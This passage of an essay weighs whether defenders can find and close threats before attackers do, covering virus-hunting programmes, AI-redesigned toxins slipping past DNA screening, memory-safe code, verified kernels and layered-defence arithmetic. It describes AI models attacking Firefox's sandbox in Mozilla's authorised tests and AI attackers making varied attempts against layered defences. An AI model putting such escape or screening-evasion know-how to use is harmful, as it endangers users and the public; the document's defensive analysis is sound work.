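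The case for AI is stronger in testing, at least for software, where a model can often try an attack and see whether it works. A working demonstration makes an idea much harder to dismiss as unrealistic. For physical attacks, models could play both sides of a war game thousands of times. Kernan said after Millennium Challenge that he would prefer to study such ideas in simulation, where staff can stop, reset and try again without wasting troops' time. According to Zenko, Bell's side learned enough from one defeat to fend off red's next attacks. More rehearsals might have taught it much more.

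Repeated play would also make the controllers' decisions easier to judge, because they could run the game with and without nerve gas and report both results. But a model playing red would probably win every time by exploiting the fleet's switched-off defences, so people would still have to check whether each victory depended on an error in the simulation. The controllers could also overrule an AI red force more easily than they overruled Van Riper, who complained to Kernan and emailed colleagues about the game until the story reached the press.

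AI could supply analysis that agencies lacked the staff to do. The CIA's counterterrorism centre created a branch for strategic assessments in July 2001, but it struggled to find the ten or so analysts it wanted, and the branch's new chief did not arrive until 10 September. A capable model could have started on the first day, read every report about flight schools and written the missing study of aircraft as weapons. But the Pentagon officials in Clarke's exercise had already said they needed permission for fighter pilots to shoot, and a model could not have given it.

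## Can biological threats be searched for and closed in advance?

In Clarke's exercise, the Pentagon had fighters to send up, but defenders facing a new virus might know exactly what was coming and still have nothing ready. Biological weapons are also Bengio's main example of an attack vector that favours the attacker, so it matters a lot whether defenders can search for biological threats the way Mozilla searches for bugs.

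### A larger space and slower tests

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and living things build nearly all of them from 20 kinds. A chain of 300 therefore has

$$20^{300} \approx 10^{390}$$

possible sequences, far too many to examine. As with the memory states of a phone, though, the size of the space is a poor guide to how hard it is to search, because nearly all of these sequences do nothing. *Beyond sequence similarity*, a paper on checking orders for synthetic DNA, argues that working proteins have to meet strict physical and chemical requirements, which a model can learn.

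Testing is a harder problem. An AI model that suspects a bug in Firefox can write a test and run it immediately. But Esvelt (2021) told the US Congress in *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction* that software can only help to predict whether a virus might infect people. Finding out whether it could cause a pandemic takes laboratory experiments. At one week per virus, a laboratory team would need about 230 years to test 12,000 viruses.

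Protecting people against a biological threat takes a long time even when a vaccine can be designed almost immediately. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in less than two days, but American regulators did not authorise it until December 2020, after most of a year of trials, and billions of people still needed doses.

### Cataloguing the viruses in animals

PREDICT, a programme of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), ran from 2009 to 2020 and tried to find dangerous viruses in animals before they reached people. The American Society for Microbiology's *Hunting for the Next Pandemic Virus* credits it with 958 new viruses, though other counts range from just over 800 to more than 1,000. Its teams collected more than 500,000 samples, according to Aatresh and Lipsitch (2025) in *What is the relationship between viral prospecting in animals and medical countermeasure development?*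 Only one of the new viruses is known to cause disease in people, and PREDICT's teams found it while helping to investigate a human outbreak.

In 2018 a group that included people from USAID and other organisations behind PREDICT proposed a much bigger search, the Global Virome Project. It would spend $1.2 billion over ten years to identify most of the unknown viruses in mammals and waterfowl that might infect people. *Building a global atlas of zoonotic viruses* (Carroll, Watson et al., 2018) estimated that more than 1.6 million viruses remained to be found, compared with about 260 already known in humans.

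Nobody knows how many viruses there are. *Predicting hosts based on early SARS-CoV-2 samples and analyzing the 2020 pandemic* gives the project's fuller estimate of 1.67 million unknown viruses, of which 631,000 to 827,000 might infect people. *How accurately can we assess zoonotic risk?* (2021) cites two much lower estimates for mammals alone, one of 320,000 viruses and a later one of 40,000, with 10,000 able to infect people. The estimates keep changing because people keep searching harder, as the title of Gibb, Albery and colleagues' *Mammal virus diversity estimates are unstable due to accelerating discovery effort* (2022) indicates. *The Global Virome in One Network (VIRION)* reports that, even on the low estimate, most databases cover at most 1 to 2 per cent of mammal viruses, and Brian's coverage of Windows was about the same.

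The total matters because very few viruses are dangerous. Esvelt thinks probably only a few hundred could cause a pandemic. If there are 300 among 1.67 million, a random sample of 958 has about a 16 per cent chance of containing at least one. If there are 300 among 40,000, the same sample should contain about seven. PREDICT looked where it expected to find dangerous viruses rather than sampling at random, but the comparison shows that we can conclude little from the number of viruses found.

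Holmes, Rambaut and Andersen objected in *Pandemics* (2018) to broad surveys of animal viruses, which they said would be "of little practical value" for understanding and mitigating outbreaks (quoted in KFF's *Disease Outbreak Prevention Funding Should Go Toward Human Surveillance*). They wanted the money spent on monitoring human populations in real time, with sequencing equipment and trained staff in the places where outbreaks are most likely. Wille, Geoghegan and Holmes later added that the data on animal viruses are so incomplete and biased that risk rankings mostly identify the animals scientists have studied most.

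Aatresh and Lipsitch asked whether finding a virus early had ever led to an early vaccine. They identified 11 viruses that scientists had isolated from animals before the first known cluster of human cases. Three of these went on to cause notable outbreaks. One of the three, Zika, had been known since 1947, became an international emergency in 2016, and still has no licensed vaccine. Ten of the 26 virus families known to infect people have no approved human vaccine. The slow step seems to be developing vaccines, just as the slow step for software maintainers with thousands of unfixed bug reports is fixing the bugs.

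Their other main argument is weaker. Only two of the seven international emergencies that the World Health Organization declared over viruses between 2009 and 2022 involved a new virus or strain. But one of those was COVID-19, which did far more harm than the other six emergencies combined, so counting emergencies understates the danger from new viruses.

Defenders of virus discovery claim benefits besides early vaccines. Carroll and colleagues expected a large catalogue of viruses to help doctors identify the cause of an outbreak sooner, and to show which animals that live close to people carry risky viruses. Vaccine developers could also test a candidate against hundreds of related viruses and choose one that protects against the whole group. *The costs and benefits of primary prevention* sharply disagrees with plans that act only after people fall ill, and calls for databases of virus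 genomes and better surveillance of viruses crossing into people.

Genetic libraries of animal coronaviruses helped scientists classify the COVID-19 virus quickly, and Aatresh and Lipsitch don't claim that virus discovery is worthless. But they reject the argument that past programmes were too small, because a bigger catalogue would face the same delays in turning knowledge into vaccines. Both sides want closer surveillance where people and animals meet, so they mainly disagree about whether to catalogue viruses that have not yet infected people.

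### When success is the danger

In October 2021 USAID announced DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million virus-hunting programme led by Washington State University. *US halts virus hunting research program amid concerns over outbreak risks* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that it aimed to collect nearly half a million specimens and find at least 12,000 new viruses, while the Lewiston Tribune (2023) reports a plan to collect more than 800,000 samples. USAID cancelled the programme in July 2023, citing the "relative risks and impact" of different ways to prevent pandemics. By then the programme had received about a tenth of its money and had not started field work, according to *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled* (Fronteras Desk).

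Many critics feared an accident. Animals known to carry such viruses have bitten biologists during sampling, and some of the biologists became infected. BMJ Group's *Move follows concerns that the $125 million dollar project could inadvertently ignite a pandemic* reports that officials in the Biden White House were among those who warned.

Esvelt, a biotechnologist at MIT, objected for a different reason, arguing that virus prediction would be most dangerous if it worked. Nature contains millions of viruses and almost none would make a weapon, so someone who wants to start a pandemic has no reason to try one at random. Once respected scientists confirm that a particular virus could spread widely, they have done the hardest part of the attacker's work. Esvelt estimated that no one yet had a credible weapon of this kind, but that thousands of people could have one after a confirmed discovery.

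Unlike a bug report, which goes to someone who can fix the program, a report on a dangerous virus reaches attackers and defenders alike, and no one can use it to make people immune within a week. Rescorla's argument against looking for bugs applies here, with much greater harm from attacks after disclosure ($C_{pub}$) and no patch to publish.

Esvelt invited Congress to assume that prediction would work perfectly and prevent every natural pandemic, of which there is about one every 20 years. That is a 5 per cent chance each year. Suppose the same knowledge gives 5,000 people the ability to cause a pandemic. The list then does more harm than good if each of them has more than a

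$$\frac{0.05}{5{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

chance of using it in a given year, assuming that deliberate and natural pandemics are equally bad. If the list prevents only a tenth of natural pandemics, the threshold falls to one in a million. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, but they are low enough that a defender of the list would need to be extremely confident in 5,000 strangers.

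Defenders have good reason to search for software flaws first, since a rogue can search with the same models as everyone else. Applying this argument to viruses assumes that attackers will find them anyway. Esvelt answered that small groups lack the ability to do this research, since leading scientists had spent well over $100 million on it without finding a truly credible threat. He thought that powerful states had little use for a weapon that would also kill their own people. If rogues can't search for these viruses, defenders who do so create the danger.

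The argument for restraint gets weaker as the research gets easier. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt expects that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people will be able to get the information needed to cause a pandemic, so he presents restraint as a way to buy time to build defences. Supporters of continued searching can also point out that natural pandemics will continue even if scientists stop. Tom Kawula of Washington State University said DEEP VZN "could have done a lot of good", and blamed politics for its end. Much of its planned work was training and equipping laboratories in partner countries, which carries little of the risk that Esvelt described.

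Publication is a large part of the problem. Carroll and colleagues planned to put their results in an open database, as biologists usually do. A smaller project could study a few viruses under tight security and share the results only with vaccine developers, but findings need confirmation by several independent laboratories to be credible, and that makes them hard to keep secret. Ohio State University's *Scientists propose framework to ID likely viral threats to human health* (2023) describes a proposal to study likely threats in the laboratory before they reach people. One of the proposers, Cody Warren, calls it "a fallacy" to expect sequences alone to reveal the next pandemic virus. Esvelt largely agrees with him about the limits of sequences, but thinks governments should stop funding the experiments that could settle the matter.

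American policy has since moved further against virus hunting. In June 2025 the National Institutes of Health ordered a network of ten research centres on emerging diseases to stop work, calling the research unsafe for Americans. According to SafetyNews, the order did not specify the risks.

### Forecasting how a known virus will change

Forecasting is easier once a virus is spreading, because defenders know which virus to study and can check their predictions against what happens. Thadani, Gurev and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from prepandemic data to forecast viral escape*, tested whether a model could have predicted how the COVID-19 virus would evolve to evade antibodies. They trained their model, EVEscape, only on data from before January 2020. It ranked possible single mutations in the part of the virus that antibodies most often target.

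Of the mutations the model ranked in its top tenth, 3 per cent had appeared more than 100 times in the global database of virus samples by December 2020, and 50 per cent had by May 2023. Laboratory experiments using antibodies from the first 17 months of the pandemic reached 46 per cent, and experiments from seven months earlier reached 32 per cent. The model therefore did about as well as the best experiments, even though it used data that were available before anyone had fallen ill.

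*Computationally designed proteins mimic antibody immune evasion in viral evolution* later applied a stricter check, which counted only the top 5 per cent of predictions and required each mutation to appear in more than 1,000 virus samples. EVEscape scored 33 per cent, and early laboratory experiments scored 15 per cent. Training EVEscape on data up to July 2022 raised its score to about 40 per cent, while adding newer experiments left the laboratory score at about 15 per cent.

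These are good results for a vaccine maker who wants to know which changes to prepare for. But the predictions are far from a complete list, and most of the top ones in the stricter check had not become common. The model also ranks mutations without giving dates, and it was right about very few in the first year, when a warning would have been most useful. It missed 43 mutations that the experiments had predicted and predicted 48 that the experiments had missed, so a defender does better to use both, as with two different bug-finding tools.

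EVEscape also started from a known virus, so it could not have shown in 2019 which animal viruses to worry about.

### Screening orders for DNA

Defenders can also guard a step that many attackers would have to take. Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare customers' requests with a list of sequences from known toxins and pathogens. Defenders therefore needed to know whether AI could design something dangerous that the software would miss.

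*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it may be possible to find and close biological threats in advance. The researchers used openly available AI tools to redesign harmful proteins, and screening software could not reliably detect the new versions. They generated more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. They then worked with four DNA companies on patches that greatly improved detection. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, they kept the problem confidential for ten months while they worked on the patches, and published only after the fix had gone out to companies around the world.

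Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* calls this the first biological "zero day", though it notes that the comparison is imperfect because nobody was known to be exploiting the gap. It is the closest biology has come to what Mozilla does. Defenders imagined an attack, used AI to test it and closed the gap before any known use. They could do this because the weakness was in software that a few companies could update, whereas a weakness in the human immune system would have been far harder to fix.

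The test took place on computers, so it did not show how many of the redesigned proteins would have worked. Later laboratory tests with harmless proteins suggested that current design tools may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and evade the updated software.

Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, then gave the patched software a harder test. Two of the four programs handled it without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and the other raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. The researchers concluded that the patched software works against the design tools now in wide use.

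They don't expect that to last. All these programs look for resemblance to a known threat, so they would miss a dangerous protein that resembled none. Software that predicts what a protein does would be a better defence, but none is ready for use. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, which describes a free screening system, also predicts that screening will restrict access to pandemic agents for many years while advances in protein design gradually undermine it. Eric Horvitz, who led the project at Microsoft, imagines updating the software continually, as Microsoft does with Windows.

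Wittmann and colleagues also released their findings in a safer way than an open catalogue of weaknesses, which attackers could use. They published their conclusions but withheld the detailed data, which other researchers can request through a biosecurity organisation. Restricting data this way is practical when only a few companies need the details to fix the weaknesses.

### Defences that need no list

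Some defences would work against a pathogen that nobody had predicted. Esvelt's programme calls for systems that can reliably detect new threats and prevent nearly all infections. Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues recommend trustworthy protective equipment, ventilation and germicidal light in *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*.

A laboratory can detect an outbreak by sequencing all the genetic material in regular sewage samples and having a computer flag any sequence that keeps becoming more common. If fragments of an unknown virus appear 10 times in one week's sample, then 20, 40 and 80 times in the next three, the pattern is suspicious even if no database contains the virus. If infections double every three days, finding an outbreak when one person in 1,000 has been infected, instead of one in 100, gains about ten days.

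Ten days is useful only if people can act in that time. Harmless microbes also multiply, so someone has to investigate each alarm. Rare sequences are expensive to find, and a virus that spreads long before it causes symptoms could infect many people before the signal is clear.

Clean air protects people without anyone identifying the threat. In a standard model of a room with well-mixed air, a person's chance of infection is

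$$1 - e^{-d},$$

where $d$ is the dose they breathe in, and $d$ falls in proportion to the supply of clean air. If an hour in a room carries a 20 per cent risk, six times as much clean air reduces it to about 4 per cent. Filters can supply that air by trapping particles of any kind. Far-UVC lamps have a similar effect, using a short-wavelength ultraviolet light that inactivates airborne microbes but barely penetrates living skin.

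Respirators work on the same principle. If a well-fitted respirator blocks 90 per cent of particles in each direction, and the infected person and their neighbour both wear one, only 1 per cent of the particles get through.

Defenders don't have to stop every infection to stop an outbreak. If each infected person would normally infect three others, an outbreak shrinks once defences prevent more than two-thirds of infections. Two independent measures that each halve transmission would reduce the number infected by each person from three to 0.75. Reducing transmission this much is a much easier target than finding every bug in a program. But it doesn't save the people infected at the start, and an attacker could try to infect very many people at once.

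The evidence for these measures is stronger in laboratories than in daily life. Filters and respirators reliably remove particles in tests, but respirators leak when they fit badly, and people take them off to eat. Far-UVC lamps perform well in test chambers, but there is much less evidence on how many infections they prevent in occupied buildings. They also produce some ozone, and researchers are still studying the effects of long-term exposure. Treating the air in a room protects people less when they stand face to face with an infected person, and it doesn't protect them at home.

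These defences also rest on a threat model, although a much broader one than a list of viruses. Air treatment works only against pathogens that travel through the air, so it would do nothing about one that spreads through food or insect bites. Sequencing relies on the threat having genes and multiplying, so it would miss a toxin.

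## Can defenders block attacks they have not found?

Some software defences stop attacks that nobody has found, just as air filters remove viruses that nobody has identified. Defenders can remove the cause of a whole class of vulnerabilities, or put several barriers in an attacker's way so that one flaw isn't enough. Where this works, they don't need to find each flaw before attackers do. Spring thought the search for flaws could never finish, and therefore recommended building systems that can withstand a breach.

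### Memory-safe languages

The widely used programming languages C and C++ let a program write past the end of its reserved memory, as in Anderson's stack overflows. An attacker can sometimes use this to take control. Memory-safe languages such as Java and Rust prevent such writes by rejecting the code at compile time or stopping the program before the write happens.

Around 2019 the developers of Android, Google's phone operating system, began moving new code to memory-safe languages while leaving most of the old code as it was. Google (2024) reports that memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024. The number of these errors fell from 223 to a projected 36 over the same period, according to Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024). Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025) reports that their share of vulnerabilities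 fell below 20 per cent for the first time in 2025.

The same figures imply that other kinds of vulnerability rose from about 70 in 2019 to 114 in 2024, although Android also grew in that time. Rewriting the wholesaler's software in any language would not fix its missing check. Log4j, a logging component with a flaw that affected hundreds of millions of devices in 2021, was written in Java, a memory-safe language. Still, Google says that memory errors tend to be more severe than other flaws and that attackers are more likely to use them, so attackers have probably lost more than the totals suggest.

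By late 2025 Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, in which its developers had found one potential memory vulnerability. The historical rate for Android's C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines. One vulnerability is too few for a reliable rate, but even if there were really five, Rust's rate would be a thousand times lower. The flaw was an overflow in "unsafe" Rust, the roughly 4 per cent of the code where programmers can do things the compiler can't fully check. The developers caught it before release, and a second defence would have made it harmless on many phones anyway. Android's default memory allocator puts forbidden areas around large blocks, so the overflow caused a crash instead of silently overwriting memory.

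Google's reason for leaving old code alone is that its flaws run out as people find and fix them. If vulnerabilities last $\lambda$ years on average, the fraction left after $t$ years is

$$e^{-t/\lambda}.$$

If vulnerabilities last 2.5 years on average, the figure Google used in a simulation, five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer of them than new code, and after 15 years only 0.25 per cent of the original vulnerabilities remain. But researchers can measure lifetimes only for vulnerabilities that somebody has found. If older tools missed some flaws almost entirely, as the 15- and 20-year-old bugs in Firefox suggest, these figures understate the danger of old code.

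Android's November 2026 update fixed 216 flaws. The worst was a memory error in C++ code that makes video thumbnails, and it could let an attacker take over a phone without the owner touching anything. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) reports that the component dates from 2017, though the flaw may be newer. It also reports that 43.6 per cent of active Android devices run versions that no longer get fixes. Those phones also don't benefit from the use of memory-safe languages in new versions.

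Writing new code in Rust, a memory-safe language, seems to add little work. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spend about 25 per cent less time in review than C++ changes, and that developers undo large Rust changes about a quarter as often as large C++ ones. Converting old code takes much more work. The Android Open Source Project's *Memory unsafety* says that rewriting all of Android's memory-unsafe code, then over 70 per cent of the platform, "isn't feasible". Outside Android, the FBI and CISA found that more than half of critical open-source projects use memory-unsafe languages, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A sensible compromise is to start with the code that reads data from untrusted sources. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, has replaced its parsers for PNG images, web fonts and JSON data with Rust versions.

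### Firefox's frozen prototypes

Developers can also remove a class of attack without switching programming languages. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a process with few permissions, while a privileged parent process handles access to the rest of the computer. Both processes run JavaScript, in which objects take their default behaviour from shared templates called prototypes, so altering a prototype changes every object that relies on it. In recent years researchers reported several ways to escape the sandbox by altering prototypes in the parent process. Mozilla froze these prototypes by default so that nobody could alter them, rather than fixing each escape separately.

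When Mozilla later used AI models to search for sandbox escapes, it saw in the logs that the models had tried this route many times and that the frozen prototypes had stopped them. This is good evidence for the approach, because Mozilla had made the change before the models tried to get round it. Mozilla doesn't say how many attempts there were, and a stronger model might succeed. The models also escaped by other routes, including a gap in RLBox, a tool that isolates outside code libraries within Firefox, so the barriers themselves can have bugs.

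### What a proof covers

The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, proved that its C code follows its specification, which rules out buffer overflows and several other classes of error. Testing and early use had revealed 16 defects in the C code before that stage of the proof, and the proof revealed another 144.

Verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C took about 20 person-years, according to *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). At the same rate, verifying Firefox's 44 million lines would take about 100,000 person-years. Adding one feature to seL4 changed less than 5 per cent of its code, but reverification took about a person-year.

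seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong:

- About 340 lines of assembly code, on ARM processors, might contain a mistake.
- So might about 1,200 lines of code that start the system.
- The hardware might not work as the model predicts, as with Rowhammer.
- A device with direct access to memory might overwrite the kernel.
- Secrets might leak through timing, as with Spectre, because the confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing.

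The list also shows defenders where to search. Brian would much rather examine 1,540 lines of assembly and start-up code than a whole operating system.

Another assumption is that the program that checks the proof is correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) described a bug in Lean, a popular proof assistant, that made a very short bogus proof of the theorem appear correct. seL4 uses a different proof assistant, Isabelle, and a small separate program can recheck Isabelle's proofs. seL4's developers consider a checking error much less likely than a failure of the other assumptions.

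A verified program also depends on unverified software to run. Between February and April 2026, Kim Morrison and the AI agent Claude Code wrote a compression library in Lean with a proof that decompressing compressed data returns the original. Liang (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, reports that 105 million fuzzing runs found no memory vulnerabilities in the library. The runs did, however, find a flaw in an unverified part that reads archives and another in Lean's runtime, the software that Lean programs need to run. The runtime flaw was a buffer overflow, according to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The main theorem also covers only data that the library compressed itself, whereas an attacker would send a damaged file.

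Two months is very little time for a verified library, so AI may be greatly reducing the work that proof requires. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model that proved 51.67 per cent of 660 important seL4 theorems. In earlier work, GPT-4 proved 27.06 per cent of a different set. But the researchers gave their model each theorem along with the definitions and supporting results that people had already worked out, and finding those was a large part of the original work. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* still found that language models struggled to produce complete proofs for systems software, even with that help. Length alone is no longer the obstacle, because Anthropic has since announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

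Companies already use proofs to verify small, important components. Amazon's Clean Rooms service lets firms analyse shared data and protects privacy with random noise. The program that generates the noise is verified by more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof, according to Lean (2026). It is also more than twice as fast as a common alternative at one of its main tasks.

### The arithmetic of layers

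Most software will have no such proof for a long time, so defenders also try to ensure that one flaw isn't enough. Suppose an attacker has to get past $k$ layers, each of which fails with probability $p$. If the layers fail independently, and so do the attempts, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p^k)^N.$$

If each layer fails 10 per cent of the time, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting through three layers but only a 0.1 per cent chance of getting through six. The attacker would need a million attempts to have a 63 per cent chance against six layers.

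Lohn (2026) uses this formula to study AI attackers in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, a paper for the Workshop on the Economics of Information Security. Today's worms mostly repeat one technique, so their attempts against a given target all succeed or all fail. AI could make every attempt different. But Lohn finds that small increases in the number or quality of defences can offset exponential increases in the number of attempts.

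The size of those increases depends on how good each layer is. In one of Lohn's examples, ten layers that each fail 43 per cent of the time keep the risk from five attempts at about 0.1 per cent. The defender would need about 17 more layers of the same quality, or about 27 in total, to keep the risk at that level against five million attempts. The wholesaler is not going to run that many security products, and Lohn acknowledges that each one may slow people down or annoy them.

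### When layers fail together

The formula can be badly wrong if the layers aren't independent. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 finds a flaw that all six layers share, perhaps because they run on the same operating system. The chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds rises from 0.1 per cent to almost 10 per cent, and adding a seventh layer with the same flaw would barely lower it.

Shared flaws are common because so many systems run the same software. Healey (2021), in *Understanding the Offense’s Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, cites an earlier warning about "common-mode failures", where one design fault makes every copy of a program fail in the same way. Cloud companies rely on one program, the virtual machine monitor, to separate customers' systems on a shared computer. According to VentureBeat, Mythos found a flaw in one such program that let a customer's system corrupt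 the host computer's memory. Every other defence that depended on that separation would have been at risk.

A skilled attacker can make layers fail together even when they have no flaw in common. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 attempts come from an expert who gets past each layer 70 per cent of the time. Each layer's average failure rate across all the attempts is still only about 11 per cent, but the expert has a 71 per cent chance of getting through all six layers at least once. A defender who measured only how well each layer stops ordinary attackers would not see this risk.

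Lohn also considers attackers who learn. If an attacker can defeat a layer at will after beating it once, the expected number of failed attempts before all the layers are broken is

$$\frac{k(1-p)}{p}.$$

With $p$ at 0.1, that is 27 for three layers and 54 for six. Doubling the layers now only doubles the attacker's work, where before it multiplied it by a thousand. Every attacker who keeps trying will eventually get in unless somebody detects the attack.

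In another of Lohn's examples, 100,000 such attackers face 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break, and the defender notices 5 per cent of attempts. The chance of even one breach is below 5 per cent. But this result depends heavily on how careful the attackers are. If they reduce detection to 1 per cent of attempts, each has about a 6 per cent chance of success, and a dozen attackers have an even chance that at least one succeeds.

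Lohn assumes that defenders repair every broken layer once they catch an intruder, and that attackers share little with each other for fear that defenders are listening. Copies of one AI system might share more, since they don't have to trust strangers. But Lohn's model leaves out an advantage for defenders. A patch or new password after one attack also stops anyone else who was using the same weakness.

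### The intruder has to stay hidden

In *The worst truism in information security*, Alex Gaynor objects to the slogan that attackers need one vulnerability while defenders must be perfect. He thinks it wrongly reduces security to removing bugs, when defenders can also limit what each program can reach, make stolen data less valuable and watch for intruders. The attacker then has to be perfect, because a thief who needs several nights to copy the wholesaler's records must avoid every alarm on every night. Gaynor considers defenders to be winning as long as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities undetected costs more than the protected assets are worth.

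This describes everyday security work better than the slogan does, but it depends on defenders having time to respond. If the wholesaler discovers the theft on the second night, it can cut off the intruder and save most of the records. But an intruder who wants to open the valves at a chemical plant only has to stay hidden until the gas escapes. Monitoring protects the plant only if the alarm comes while somebody can still stop the valves from opening.

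Gaynor's test also assumes an attacker who wants the assets for their value, but people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual would spend far more than the assets are worth. Gaynor warns that defenders who plan for amateurs will do badly if the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, attacks them.

A risk that is acceptable at one site may be far too high across many. If 1,000 laboratories or power plants each have a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophic breach in a year, and the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. Six good layers of defence at each site would reduce the risk from repeated attempts, but the number of sites could still make a breach somewhere likely.

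### Using search to choose defences

AI search can help defenders decide which classes of flaw to remove. Mozilla published details of a dozen of the Firefox bugs its AI search found, and at least five involve a program using memory it has already released, an error that Rust prevents outside unsafe code. The sample is small and Mozilla chose it somewhat arbitrarily, but a developer could sort hundreds of finds by cause and fix the most common one. Mozilla also learned from the AI's failed attacks that freezing the prototypes had worked.

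Defenders can also use search to test whether the failures of different layers are linked. Directly confirming that six layers all fail at once in only one of a million attempts would take millions of attempts, but pairs of layers are much easier to test. If two layers each fail 10 per cent of the time independently, both should fail in about ten of 1,000 attempts. If both fail in 50, something links them, and the defender can look for a shared program, password or administrator.

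To test an inner layer properly, the defender has to let the attacking model past the outer ones. Mozilla lets its models rewrite the code inside Firefox's sandbox, as though an attacker had already taken control there, and then try to get out. The wholesaler could similarly give a tester the clerk's password and see how far the tester gets.
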